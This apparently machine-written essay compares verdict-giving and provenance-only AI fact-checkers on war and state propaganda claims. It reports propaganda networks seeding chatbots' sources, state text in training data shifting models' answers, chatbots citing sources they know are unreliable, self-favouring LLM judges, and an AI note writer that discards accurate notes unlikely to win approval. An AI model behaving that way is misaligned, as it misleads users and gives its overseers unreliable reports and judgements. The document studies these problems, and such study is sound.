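(1 ÷ 9) × 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ÷ 9,

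which is a probability of 99%. If nine of them copied the tenth, there is only one doubling. The odds are then 2 to 9, or 18%.

| Independent origins | Odds that the claim is true | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 to 9 | 18% |
| 2 | 4 to 9 | 31% |
| 4 | 16 to 9 | 64% |
| 6 | 64 to 9 | 88% |
| 10 | 1,024 to 9 | 99% |

A copy adds no evidence because the site would have published it whether or not the claim was true. The Pravda sites, for example, republish what state media produce without checking it. An assistant that counted ten of their pages as ten independent reports would call the claim true even under a strict confidence threshold. An assistant that listed the ten pages would leave the counting to the user, who would see ten names and have to open several pages to notice that the text is the same.

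Copied claims can also spread through sites that people trust. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* reports that Wikipedia contributors had repeatedly used Pravda sites as references. A claim from a sanctioned broadcaster could therefore reach a chatbot as both a Pravda article and a Wikipedia entry, without the broadcaster's name on either.

### What a signed photograph proves

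A signed record of a file's history can settle some questions about where a picture or video came from. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of technology and media companies, maintains a standard for these records, which users see as "Content Credentials". When a camera or editing program saves a file, it calculates a hash, a short code that changes if the file does, and signs the record and the hash with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key and recalculate the hash.

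If both checks succeed, the file hasn't changed since it was signed, and the signature came from somebody who had the key. The checks don't show that the picture's caption is true. A camera will sign a genuine photograph of a staged scene, or of a screen with a fake on it. A signed picture of the damaged cathedral in Kyiv would be good evidence that the roof burned, but it wouldn't show whose weapon hit it. The signing can also go wrong. In 2025, Nikon revoked its certificates after a photographer showed that one of its cameras would sign pictures it hadn't taken.

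The records are also easy to lose. Many social networks and messaging apps strip them out when they compress a file, and a screenshot is a new file with no history. An invisible watermark, which the standard allows, can link a stripped copy back to its stored record, but only if somebody added one. So a missing record is only weak evidence that a photograph is fake. Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of genuine war photographs reach users with their credentials intact, and no fakes do. If a photograph had a 50% chance of being genuine, learning that it has no credentials would lower that chance only to 49%.

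Either design can help a guilty person dismiss real footage as fake. The legal scholars Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron call this advantage the "liar's dividend," and it arises once everyone knows that convincing fakes exist. A verdict assistant may wrongly call the footage fake, as Gemini did with the market fire in the United Arab Emirates. A provenance-only assistant may correctly state that the video has no Content Credentials, which many users will take as a sign of forgery. The assistant should at least add that most genuine footage has none either.

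### Every defence involves judging sources

An assistant's most useful defence is probably to trace copies back to one origin by comparing their wording, following their links and looking for the earliest version. Claude did this for Volnoye when it noticed that all the reports led to the Defence Ministry. But deciding what counts as a copy takes judgement. If Reuters and the Russian agency TASS both report a ministry's statement, they are two sources for whether the ministry made it but only one for whether it is true. If the Reuters correspondent also visited the village, there are two sources for whether it is true as well.

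Identifying who owns a site helps with outlets that hide their backers. Maristany de las Casas found that ChatGPT had cited, alongside verified sources, a little-known Azerbaijani website that had reposted an RT article. An answer that named only the website would have been accurate but would have hidden what the user most needed to know, that the article came from RT. Assistants often omit even public information about their sources. In the Latvian study, they rarely said that a source was affiliated with a state. The think tank Demos examined 3,000 answers about claims from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a sanctioned Russian organisation that the mercenary leader Yevgeny Prigozhin founded. In 31% of them, according to InternetUA's *ШІ відтворює російські фейки* (2026), the models used the foundation's claims without mentioning where they came from.

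An assistant may cite a source even when it can identify that source as unreliable. OpenAI's o3, a model from 2025, could explain that the Pravda network was unreliable, but it cited the network in reply to two of seven prompts in an experiment described in the newsletter of the AI critic Gary Marcus. A developer can block unreliable sites, but the blocklist needs constant updating as new ones appear. Blocking sites also may not change the answers much. When GDI gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude, they appeared in its search results for one of 34 answers instead of 30. Yet 10 answers agreed with the false claim in one condition and 13 in the other, a difference small enough to be chance. Sadeghi describes the same problem on a larger scale, with some chatbots no longer citing Pravda by May 2025 but repeating the same stories from other propaganda sites.

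Ownership is also a poor guide to whether a particular report is true. Ukraine's Security Service belongs to a government at war, yet it had the best physical evidence about the monastery. Someone must also decide which state-funded outlets deserve a warning, and that decision can greatly change the result. FDD, for example, put Al Jazeera in the same category as Pravda.

When an article credits its claim to another publisher, an assistant can check whether that publisher said it. This check would have exposed both the *Le Point* video and the false summary of the French paper. The assistant must find the publisher's genuine website, which may be behind a paywall, and not a clone. If it can't find the story there, it must decide whether that means the story doesn't exist.

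Finally, an assistant can say that reliable sources are missing. Alyukov and colleagues suggest that search engines should pass their warnings about data voids on to chatbots, and the Council on Foreign Relations article also recommends that AI companies flag thin sourcing. Missing reports can also be evidence against a claim. Suppose, using invented figures, that independent monitors would report a real capture of a village 80% of the time and would wrongly report one that hadn't happened 5% of the time. If they report nothing, the odds that the capture happened are multiplied by 0.20 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.21. The probability of the claim with ten copies and one origin then falls from 18% to about 4%. But this works only if the assistant knows which sources would have reported the event by then. Nobody would expect the monitors to have covered a village captured an hour ago.

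A provenance-only assistant still has to judge sources, even though it can avoid judging claims. Judging sources may be easier, because a developer can work out who owns a website, or how often it corrects its mistakes, before anyone asks about a particular claim, and outsiders can check the work. But the assistant will reuse each judgement, so if it wrongly trusts an imitation encyclopedia, it will be wrong about the origin of every claim in that encyclopedia.

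## Can either design be politically neutral?

Both designs depend on judgements about sources, and those judgements can favour one side of a dispute. Whether that makes an assistant biased depends on which of at least three meanings of neutrality people have in mind. An assistant gives *equal treatment* if it handles mirror-image requests alike, so that a user who wants the case for a policy gets as much help as one who wants the case against it. It has *equal error rates* if it makes mistakes as often against one side as against the other. It has *acceptance* if people on opposing sides find its answers fair.

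An assistant can be neutral in how it treats governments without being neutral in its effects. If it repeated whatever each government said about an air strike, it would treat the governments equally, but its errors would mostly benefit whichever government lied more.

### Equal accuracy, unequal verdicts

Suppose an assistant checks 100 claims from each of two countries at war. It is right 90% of the time for both countries, on true claims and on false ones. In the sample, 60 of country A's claims are false and 30 of country B's are. (All these figures are invented.)

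| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| False claims in the sample | 60 | 30 |
| False claims that it calls false | 54 | 27 |
| True claims that it calls false | 4 | 7 |
| Total "false" verdicts | 58 | 34 |

The assistant calls A's claims false far more often than B's, although it is equally accurate about both countries. A's supporters will cite the totals as proof of bias. B's supporters can complain that 21% of the "false" verdicts against B are wrong (7 of 34), compared with 7% of those against A (4 of 58). B made fewer false claims, so mistakes make up a larger share of the "false" verdicts against it.

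The developer could make the totals equal by withdrawing 24 of the "false" verdicts against A. But only 4 of the 58 are mistakes, so at least 20 of A's false claims would go uncorrected.

The totals also depend on who picks the claims, so the 60% describes only the sample, not everything country A says. NPR's test, for example, included no false claims from Ukraine or the United States, so it can't show whether chatbots reject those just as well. To find out, researchers would have to include cases such as the probably synthetic picture of the burning cathedral that a Ukrainian church spokesperson shared.

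### What the companies' tests measure

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish tests of political bias, and both mainly measure equal treatment. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 questions on 100 topics. Each topic has five questions, with wording that ranges from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. GPT-5 graded the answers from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased, by looking for five faults:

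- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's slant
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side more fully where several legitimate views exist
- refusing to discuss politics without a good reason

The two GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower for bias than the older o3 and GPT-4o, whose worst-case scores were 0.138 and 0.107. All the models stayed close to neutral on mildly slanted questions and did worse on charged ones, especially liberal ones. OpenAI estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers in ordinary use show any sign of political bias, but most of those answers have nothing to do with politics. If 1% of answers were political, up to 1% of those could be biased under the same estimate.

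Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) uses 1,350 pairs of prompts, each pair approaching a topic from opposing perspectives. A Claude model grades whether the two answers match in depth, engagement and strength of evidence. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, GPT-5 89% and Meta's Llama 4 66%. The small gaps mean little, partly because Anthropic gave Claude a system prompt that asks for even-handedness and ran GPT-5 and Gemini without any system prompt.

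Newer Claude models score higher. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) gives Mythos 5.1 a score of 98.3% without a system prompt, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5. Mythos 5.1 refused 2.1% of the political prompts, down from 5.1% for Mythos 5. The score rose because the model handled requests for humorous political stories and for persuasion more fairly, and those requests have little to do with checking facts.

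A high score doesn't mean that each answer is balanced, because the main measure compares two answers with each other and not with the evidence. Claude Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views in only 46% of its answers. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) adds a check on tone by comparing a model's rhetoric when it praises or criticises matched subjects, such as Obama and Reagan. None of these measures shows whether the answers are true, or whether people on both sides would call them fair.

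The tests are also a poor guide to disputes between countries, since both focus on American politics. OpenAI left web search out of its test because separate systems find and select the sources, but selecting sources is most of what a provenance-only assistant does.

Factual questions that mirror each other may also differ in how much evidence supports each side. The evidence for "Show that Russia hit the monastery" and "Show that Ukraine hit the monastery" is very unequal, so a grader that expected equally strong evidence in both answers would penalize an honest assistant. Equal treatment of contested claims has to mean applying the same standard of evidence to each. If drone wreckage presented by a Ukrainian agency is enough to blame Russia for a strike, comparable wreckage presented by a Russian agency should be enough to blame Ukraine.

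### Is it neutral to withhold the verdict?

An assistant that never gives verdicts can't rule against one country more often than against another. Withholding verdicts also spares the developer a conflict of interest. When an American company's assistant rules on a dispute between the United States and Iran, the company's own government is a party to that dispute. If the assistant only reports who said what, users in both countries can start from the same record.

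Showing only where claims come from still requires choosing and describing the sources. An answer that calls Xinhua "Chinese state media" and the BBC "a British broadcaster" encourages readers to trust the BBC more. That distinction is defensible, since the Chinese government controls what Xinhua publishes and the British government doesn't control the BBC's reporting. It is still a judgement, and plenty of readers in China would dispute it.

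Giving each side equal space doesn't solve the problem, because it can create a false balance that helps the country making more false claims. Suppose readers of such answers believe half of each country's true claims and half of its false ones. In the example, they would believe 30 false claims from country A and 15 from country B, and reject 20 of A's true claims and 35 of B's.

Supporters of the provenance-only design can reply that users can contest a choice of sources they can see. If an answer about the monastery cites ICOMOS but not UNESCO, a Russian reader can object and ask for both. A reader who sees only the word "false" can dispute the conclusion but not the reasons for it. This is an advantage over a bare verdict, although readers won't notice that a source is missing unless they know it exists.

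Readers who can see an assistant's sources can object to them whether or not the assistant also gives a verdict. This is a good argument for showing sources in both designs, but a much weaker one for leaving out the verdict.

### The same question in another language

An assistant can also fail to give equal treatment by answering the same question differently in different languages. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, traced one cause of this through six studies, five of them about China. They searched CulturaX, an open collection of web text that developers use to train models, for long passages matching text from about 730,000 articles that the Chinese state had scripted or selected for publication.

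About 3.1 million Chinese-language documents matched, which is 1.64% of the Chinese part of the collection and 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, 3% to 24% matched, depending on the keyword. Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so a developer who labelled or removed state media outlets would miss most of the copies.

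Waight and colleagues gave extra training to Llama 2, a small open model, to find out whether such text changes a model's answers. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to China's government than the original model's in almost 80% of comparisons. Ordinary Chinese web text had a similar but weaker effect. The original model answered that China was an autocracy, while the version trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that it was a democratic country.

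Commercial models show a similar pattern. Nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions in Chinese and English, after the answers were translated into one language. They found the answer to the Chinese prompt more favourable to China's government 75.3% of the time. For questions that weren't about China, the figure was about 50%, as expected by chance.

The last study covered 37 countries, each home to most speakers of its main language. Models prompted in the local language favoured the government more in countries with less press freedom. This is only a correlation, and such countries differ in other ways. GPT-3.5 is an old model, but Waight and colleagues replicated the language comparisons with the newest models available when the paper came out.

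These studies measure how favourable an answer is, not whether it is true. If a model's answers are more favourable to Beijing in Chinese than in English, the Chinese answers may repeat propaganda or the English ones may be too harsh, and comparing the two doesn't show which. The Llama experiment does show that state-scripted text can cause such a shift.

NewsGuard's July 2026 audit measured falsehoods directly. Lin and Blachez published the rates for each language, each subject, and each combination of the two.

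| False claims about | Asked in English | Asked in Mandarin |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 33% | 38% |
| The West | 15% | 25% |

Someone who asked about Taiwan in English was more likely to get a false answer than someone who asked about the West in Mandarin. Using an English-language assistant therefore offers little protection against false answers on a subject that few English-language outlets cover.

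The figures for individual chatbots are much less certain. Lin and Blachez describe Meta AI as 2.5 times as likely to give a false answer in Mandarin as in English, based on a rise from 10% to 25%. But each chatbot answered only 20 ordinary questions in each language, so the rise is from two false answers to five. All ten claims also favoured China, so the audit can't show whether the chatbots are as likely to accept falsehoods that harm it.

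The chatbots' wording also changed with the language. Stock phrases from Chinese officials, such as "Taiwan is an inalienable part of China", appeared in 7% of the English answers and 18% of the Mandarin ones. A fact-checker can't simply mark that phrase true or false, because it asserts a position on Taiwan's status. An assistant that repeats it without attribution takes a side, even though it gets no checkable fact wrong. A provenance-only assistant could avoid taking a side by attributing the phrase to the Chinese government.

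In a further audit, *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West, Their Chatbots Fail*, Lin and Blachez (2026) report that seven Chinese chatbots failed to debunk pro-China falsehoods 53% of the time, compared with 24% for ten Western ones. Most of the gap came from refusals, which NewsGuard counted as failures. A user who gets a refusal hasn't received a falsehood, so the 53% overstates how often the Chinese chatbots mislead people.

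The refusals are still not neutral, because they cluster on subjects that Beijing considers sensitive. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* explains that Chinese regulations require companies to restrict politically sensitive content. Other influences are harder to separate because, as *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* points out, a model's home region affects its training data, the languages it supports and its moderation rules all at once.

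Selective answering carries the same risk. An assistant that withholds verdicts because the evidence is thin can be neutral if it applies the same threshold to everyone. If it withheld verdicts more often when a powerful government made false claims, it would be protecting that government, even if every verdict it gave was correct.

### Notes that people on both sides accept

A single chatbot has trouble earning acceptance across party lines, as the partisan split in Americans' reactions to Grok showed. In Community Notes, X's system of user-written corrections, volunteers rate each proposed note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X shows a note to everyone only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful, a way of ranking content called bridging.

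In simplified form, the software models each rating as a sum:

predicted rating = overall average + rater's leniency + note's score + (rater's viewpoint × note's slant).

It then looks for the values that best fit all the ratings. It infers raters' viewpoints from how they have rated other notes, without being given their politics. In practice these viewpoints run from left to right, as Li and Bakker explain in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026). The last term absorbs the support that a note gets from people who share its slant, and the note's score is the helpfulness that remains.

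Suppose 90 right-leaning raters have a viewpoint of +1 and 10 left-leaning raters have one of −1. The overall average is 0.4, and all the raters are equally lenient. (These values are invented.) The right-leaning raters give note X an average of 1.0 and the left-leaning ones give it 0.2, so

0.4 + score + slant = 1.0 and 0.4 + score − slant = 0.2.

Solving for note X gives a score of 0.2 and a slant of 0.4. Both groups give note Y an average of 0.8, so its score is 0.4 and its slant is zero. Bridging therefore ranks Y first, even though X has the higher simple average across all 100 ratings, at 0.92 against 0.80.

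The method measures agreement rather than truth. Both sides can share a mistake, and one side can refuse to accept a fact. The notes that pass do seem accurate, at least on some subjects. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of notes about COVID-19 vaccines that found 97% of them entirely accurate. A left-to-right scale may also fail to separate Russians from Ukrainians, so a note about their war could win over both American parties and still persuade only one side of the conflict.

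### An AI that writes the notes

Since September 2025, X has let outside developers run AI systems that propose notes, while people still rate the notes. Li and Bakker tested an AI writer this way from November 2025 to January 2026. Grok searched the web and X for evidence, with instructions to include sources from across the political spectrum. GPT-5-mini then decided whether a post needed a note and, if so, wrote it. The system published 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts. Li and Bakker used 108,169 ratings to compare these notes with 1,332 that people had written on the same posts.

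Raters on the left, in the centre and on the right all rated the AI's notes higher than the human ones on average. In the statistical model, the AI's estimated advantage was about 10 points on a 100-point scale among neutral and left-leaning raters, but only about 1 point among right-leaning ones. The model also implies that the raters furthest to the right preferred the human notes.

X nevertheless showed a smaller share of the AI's notes (13.07%) than of the human notes (18.02%). Timing probably explains much of this. AI writers could see a post only after enough users had flagged it, so on posts with both kinds of note, two-thirds of the human notes came first. The AI's notes had a median of 22 ratings, compared with 51 for the human notes, and the software pulls the scores of notes with few ratings towards zero.

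To remove this handicap, Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post. The AI notes then averaged 0.21 and the human notes 0.18, a small but statistically significant difference. When the same person rated an AI note and a human note on the same post, the two ratings were equal 71% of the time, the AI note was rated higher 15.8% of the time, and the human note was rated higher 13.2% of the time.

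Raters could also tick reasons for their ratings, and these suggest that they found the AI's notes fairer and better sourced than human notes, but not more accurate. Among raters who criticized a note, 15.4% called the AI's notes argumentative or biased, compared with 22.3% for human notes. They ticked "incorrect" about equally often, at 24.0% for the AI's notes and 22.6% for human notes. Raters also praised the AI's sources more often. The AI cited Reuters in 7.7% of its notes and X in 4.2%, while people cited Reuters in 1.6% and X in 18.7%.

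The most common fault that distinguished the AI's notes from human ones was that they weren't needed. Critics gave this reason in 36.6% of their ratings of AI notes and 25.7% of their ratings of human notes. Often, the AI had taken a joke or an opinion literally. A chatbot has less of this problem because its user has asked for an answer.

AI writers have since become a large part of the system. Miller and colleagues, who work on Community Notes at SpaceXAI, the company behind Grok, report that their own AI writer produced 41% of all proposed notes in June 2026 and 52% of those that X showed. Most of its notes still never reached the public. In the four main feeds of candidate posts, X showed a note from the AI writer on between 7.9% and 10.5% of the posts for which the writer had submitted notes.

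Disagreement between the two sides is only part of the reason. A note needs about ten ratings before X will show it, and 54% of the notes still awaiting a decision had fewer than that. The process is also slower than someone asking a chatbot about a missile strike would want. The median post was more than three hours old when it appeared in the largest feed and about ten hours old when it appeared in the smallest.

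The SpaceXAI writer also shows what can happen when an AI is optimised for acceptance. Its developers trained parts of it on notes that people had found helpful. It discards drafts that seem unlikely to win approval, and it can delete a published note after as few as three ratings if a model predicts that the note will fail. This saves volunteers' time, but it selects for notes that people will agree on. An accurate, well-sourced note that blamed a Russian drone for the monastery fire could still be deleted because too many of its early raters sympathised with Russia.

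## How could the two designs be tested against each other?

Nobody seems to have run an experiment that gives some people verdicts on claims about wars or foreign governments and shows others only where those claims come from. Most existing tests score the assistant, not its users. Many, like NPR's, use only false claims, so an assistant could pass by rejecting everything. NPR's test also counts any answer without a verdict as a failure.

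Including true claims in the test can change the result. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent Large Language Models* (2026) tested two fact-checking bots, one restricted to left-wing sources and the other to right-wing ones. The left-wing bot labelled 90–91% of false headlines correctly and the right-wing bot 85–91%. The gap was wider on true headlines, where the left-wing bot got 88–91% right and the right-wing bot 80–86%, so a test with only false headlines would have hidden most of it.

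*Defending against LLM Propaganda* (Ortu, Yook and colleagues, 2025) uses a more balanced dataset of 500 contested historical events from 45 countries, each with a factual and a revisionist account. An assistant that rejected every account would get only half of them right. But somebody still had to decide which account was factual, and that decision is much harder for a current war.

### The Estonian propaganda benchmark

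The Institute of the Estonian Language made that decision for its Propaganda Resistance benchmark. According to The Decoder's *How easily can Russian propaganda fool AI models?*, the institute asked 60 models 75 questions about 14 Russian propaganda narratives, in three languages and with neutral, biased and manipulative wordings. Claude Opus 4.5 scored each answer from 1 to 5, where 1 means the answer repeated Russian talking points. Claude models took the top places, led by Claude Fable 5 with an overall score of 95.2. Desmarais (2026) reported in *New report raises concerns over Russian propaganda spread by Europe’s flagship AI* that all four of Mistral's models scored below 40%.

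A Claude model was therefore judging other Claude models, and they came first. They may have been the best, but we can't tell from the ranking alone whether the judge favoured them.

Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, show how to test whether a model favours answers from its own family. They had four families of open models judge one another's answers in 9,312 comparisons. Mainly because Qwen's answers were better and Yi's were worse, the Qwen judge at first seemed strongly biased towards Qwen and the Yi judge seemed unbiased. The researchers then kept the answers the same and changed the judge. Every family did better with its own judge than with the others, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. None of those models was a Claude, but *Play Favorites* (2025) found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured its own answers, while two weaker Claude models hardly did.

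A bias of that size would be far too small to explain the gap between Claude and Mistral, though it could easily change the order of the top few models. The comparison is rough because Awuni and colleagues measured choices between two answers, while the institute used a five-point scale. To check for this bias, the institute could have the same answers scored by models from other companies and by people who don't know which model wrote them.

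Disinformation experts at Propastop, an Estonian group that monitors propaganda, validated the Claude judge, which is good evidence that its scores resemble those of Estonian specialists. The validation would rule out favouritism towards Claude's answers only if the judge matched the experts as closely on those answers as on other models' answers. It also can't show that the experts' standard is fair, since they and the institute come from the same side of the dispute.

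The Estonian government funds the institute, as Trabucchi notes in *European AI and the propaganda test*. The institute calls its leaderboard independent on its page, *Keelemudelite mõõdupuu*, and publishes the data behind it. Estonia borders Russia and has a strong interest in the subject, but this doesn't make the institute's answer key wrong. One narrative, for example, is that Russia is legitimately evacuating Ukrainian children from war zones, but the International Criminal Court, which Estonia doesn't control, issued arrest warrants over their deportation in 2023.

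Other narratives are harder to score. One is that NATO broke promises not to expand eastwards after German reunification. No treaty contains such a promise, but historians still argue about what Western officials told Soviet leaders in 1990. Another is that the Soviet Union was a peaceful power that selflessly liberated Europe, which is an interpretation of several decades, not a single fact. Desmarais describes a score of 5 as a "balanced" response, so an answer that set out the NATO argument without judging whether it was true might do well on this test and fail NPR's.

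A Russian institute could copy the benchmark's format and reverse the answers. Ihor Samokhodskyi describes in the Kyiv Independent how he asked Alice, Russia's most popular AI assistant, about the war and was told that Ukraine had started it and that the massacre in Bucha was staged. Alice might well come first on a Russian version of the benchmark, and Russian experts could validate the judge. The Estonian answer key is preferable on Bucha because it matches evidence that neither government controls, such as commercial satellite images that show bodies in the streets while Russian troops held the town.

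The Estonian test also can't compare the two designs, because the models had no web search and couldn't trace a claim to its source. Mistral objected that the institute had tested the company's "raw" models instead of its product, which filters out questionable sources. That is a reasonable complaint about a ranking of assistants, though other companies build products on the raw models.

### Measuring the quality of provenance

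An answer that only shows provenance can still be scored on whether the cited pages support it. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) found that about one in nine claims in the Overviews lacks support. They ran 55,393 trending searches in March and April 2026, split the resulting Overviews into 98,020 claims, and had a Grok model compare each claim with the cited pages.

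| Result | Share of claims |
|---|---|
| The pages support the claim | 89.0% |
| No cited page mentions it | 7.0% |
| A cited page contradicts it | 2.7% |
| The cited pages disagree with each other | 1.4% |

Human reviewers agreed with Grok on 98 of 100 sampled claims. The 11% figure for unsupported claims may still be too high, because the researchers didn't read cited pages on social media. If those pages supported every claim they could have, the figure would fall to about 5.3%. But readers see whole answers, and 58% of the Overviews contained at least one claim the researchers counted as unsupported.

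The share of claims that a test can check also matters. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), a study of Overviews on medical questions, could score only 12,175 of 24,060 statements against a cited source. A company could raise its support rate by citing only the claims it was surest of, so a fair test must also report the uncited ones.

A page can support a claim and still be unreliable, so researchers also rate the sources. Xu and colleagues used a scale from 0 to 1 on which Reuters scores 1.00 and Facebook 0.41. The sites that Overviews cited averaged 0.73, against 0.61 for all links on the first page of results. The Overviews did slightly worse than the top link alone (0.74 against 0.78), so whether they improve on ordinary search depends on how far down the page people read. Better sources also didn't reliably bring better-supported claims.

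Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants*, combined the two measures by checking whether a *credible* source supported each statement. They put 100 debunked claims to GPT-4o, GPT-5, Perplexity and Qwen Chat. On the war in Ukraine, the assistants cited around 130 disinformation sources, about three-quarters of them with links to Russian propaganda outlets. But disinformation sources made up at most 4.6% of any assistant's rated citations.

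This method would miss much of what matters in a provenance-only answer. It leaves out websites that have no credibility rating, and a newly cloned news site won't have one. It also leaves out statements that report someone else's claim, because the checking software tended to treat them as the assistant's own claims and mark them false. Leaving them out makes sense when testing verdicts, but a provenance-only answer consists of statements like "Russia's Defence Ministry said that a Patriot missile hit the monastery."

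To score those sentences, two researchers could trace each claim independently before they see the assistant's answer. They would write down the earliest source they can find and the main evidence on each side. They would then give the assistant's answer one score for finding the right origin and another for the share of their evidence it included. If they listed eight items and the answer included six of them, it would score 75% on coverage. If the two researchers disagreed about the origin, the right answer would be that the origin is unclear.

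### Choosing the claims and writing the answers

A fair trial could use equal numbers of true, false and unresolved claims. Some of the true claims should sound like propaganda, and some of the false ones should come from governments that the participants trust. A good answer about an unresolved claim would express doubt at the time of the trial, though some of these claims will be settled within months.

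Governments sometimes settle such claims by admitting what they had denied. In January 2020, Iran denied for three days that it had shot down a Ukrainian airliner near Tehran, then admitted it. In August 2021, the US military defended a drone strike in Kabul as an attack on Islamic State, then admitted the next month that it had killed ten civilians. Researchers can't simply test a current assistant on these two cases, because its training data covers how they ended. They would need to collect new claims, save the assistant's answers and the pages it found that day, and wait for the claims to be settled.

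The same model should produce every answer from the same saved pages, so that only the display differs. Researchers would then assign participants at random to one of four groups:

- a verdict with a stated confidence
- provenance only
- both
- a page of ordinary search results

An editor would remove any sentence in the provenance-only answers that states a conclusion. Comparing the second and third groups shows how adding a verdict affects people who already have the evidence, and comparing the first and third shows the effect of adding evidence to a verdict.

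The closest existing trial is by Jaidka, Mujtahid and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning*. About 2,200 people in the United States, India and Singapore judged real photographs, some of which had false captions. One group got no help, one got links, one read an explanation, and one talked to a chatbot that asked questions and gave its verdict only at the end. The chatbot most improved people's ability to tell true from false, but by less than a tenth of a standard deviation. All three kinds of help reduced people's willingness to share false claims by similar amounts.

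A week later, without help, none of the groups had kept an advantage. The chatbot group had declined compared with the group that never had help, and in India this happened even on claims the chatbot hadn't discussed. A trial of verdicts and provenance should therefore test people again after a week or more, because a single session can't show whether provenance teaches people to check claims for themselves, as its supporters often hope.

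### What to measure

Every participant should be asked the same question, which is how likely the claim is to be true. Warren and colleagues dropped a similar question after their pilot and instead asked whether to use the AI's prediction or do more research, but the new question would make no sense to people who hadn't seen a prediction. A comparison of the two designs needs to record whether people ignore the verdict when they have the evidence, as some did in that pilot.

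If people state the probability that a claim is true, researchers can measure both accuracy and calibration. They can count an answer as correct when it falls on the right side of 50%, and use the Brier score for calibration. They should also record how long people take and let them stop reading when they like, since a design that works only when people spend four minutes on a claim will fail most users.

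Overreliance is harder to define for people who never see a verdict. Researchers can address this by recording the assistant's verdict for every claim but hiding it from the provenance-only and search groups. They can then compare all four groups on the claims where the verdict was wrong to measure overreliance, and on the claims where it was right to measure underreliance. They also need a separate comparison for claims where the assistant got the origin wrong.

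A good assistant makes few mistakes, so the trial would have to include extra claims that it got wrong. An assistant that is right 90% of the time would misjudge only about six of 60 settled claims. The researchers would later weight the results to match the assistant's normal error rate. They should also wait until the end to tell participants how well they did, or participants would notice the extra errors and learn to distrust the assistant.

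To test resistance to manipulation, researchers could plant false pages in a private copy of the web, so that nobody outside the trial sees them. These might include ten copies of one invented story, a cloned magazine and an imitation encyclopedia. Changing a verdict and getting onto a list of sources are different kinds of success, so the fairest measure is how far each one moves people's beliefs. As an invented example, suppose the planted pages change 5% of verdicts, and each changed verdict moves people 40 points towards the falsehood. The average shift is 0.05 × 40 = 2 points. If the same pages appear in half of the provenance-only answers and move people 6 points each time, the average shift is 0.5 × 6 = 3 points. The verdict design would then be harder to manipulate, even though each changed verdict moves people further.

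A test of neutrality would use pairs of claims that make the same accusation, such as shelling a hospital, against opposite sides, with about equally strong evidence for each. Participants should come from both countries in a conflict and from countries outside it. They would also rate how fair each answer was.

### How many people and claims?

Suppose people get 71% of claims right with one design and 79% with the other. These were roughly the scores in the DeepMind study for people without help and people with evidence, on sentences the AI got right. Researchers usually want at least an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the 5% significance level. The number of independent judgements needed in each group is then

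*n* = 2.8² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

= 7.84 × (0.2059 + 0.1659) ÷ 0.08² ≈ 455.

The 2.8 combines the significance level (1.96) and the 80% chance of detection (0.84).

One person's judgements aren't independent, because some people are better at the task than others. If each participant judges *m* claims and the correlation between one person's results is *r*, the number of judgements needed grows by a factor of 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*. With ten claims each and a correlation of 0.05, the factor is 1.45, so each group needs about 660 judgements instead of 455, or 66 people. The table applies the same calculation to other results from the DeepMind study.

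| Comparison | Accuracy | Independent judgements per group | With ten claims per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence against no help, AI right | 79% and 71% | 455 | 660 |
| Evidence against verdict with evidence and reasoning, AI wrong | 64% and 45% | 104 | 151 |
| The same two displays, all the hard sentences | 73.3% and 69.8% | 2,600 | 3,770 |

The last row is closest to the real choice between the designs, and it needs nearly six times as many judgements as the first. Overreliance is much easier to detect because the difference is large. But only judgements on wrong verdicts count towards the 151, so if a quarter of the claims have wrong verdicts, each group needs about 600 judgements in total. Comparing all four groups with each other, or analysing each side of a conflict separately, would require even more judgements.

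More people can't make up for too few claims. Provenance may help a lot with a fake photograph and not at all with a secret arms deal. Suppose its benefit varies between claims with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. Even with unlimited participants, detecting an average difference of 8 points would take at least

(2.8 × 15 ÷ 8)² ≈ 28 claims,

and detecting 3.5 points would take 144. NPR used 15 stories and the Estonian institute 14 narratives. A trial that could detect the smaller difference would need several hundred claims, with each participant judging a random few.

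### What the results would show

If the trial repeated the pattern of the DeepMind study, neither design would be clearly better. Developers could then use the trial's figures to recalculate how accurate an assistant must be on geopolitical claims before its verdicts do more good than harm.

The group that saw both would show whether sources protect people from a bad verdict, as is commonly hoped. If its members accepted as many wrong verdicts as the verdict-only group, the sources would be giving little protection. If they accepted fewer and did just as well when the verdict was right, there would be little reason to show a verdict without its sources. The remaining question would be whether the provenance-only group did even better on the claims where the verdict was wrong.

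The test should also check whether users shown a claim's provenance do better than users with ordinary search. If both groups were equally accurate and took equally long, the assistant's tracing would not have helped. If they were equally accurate but the provenance group took half the time, showing provenance would still be useful, but the result would be a weak argument for withholding verdicts.

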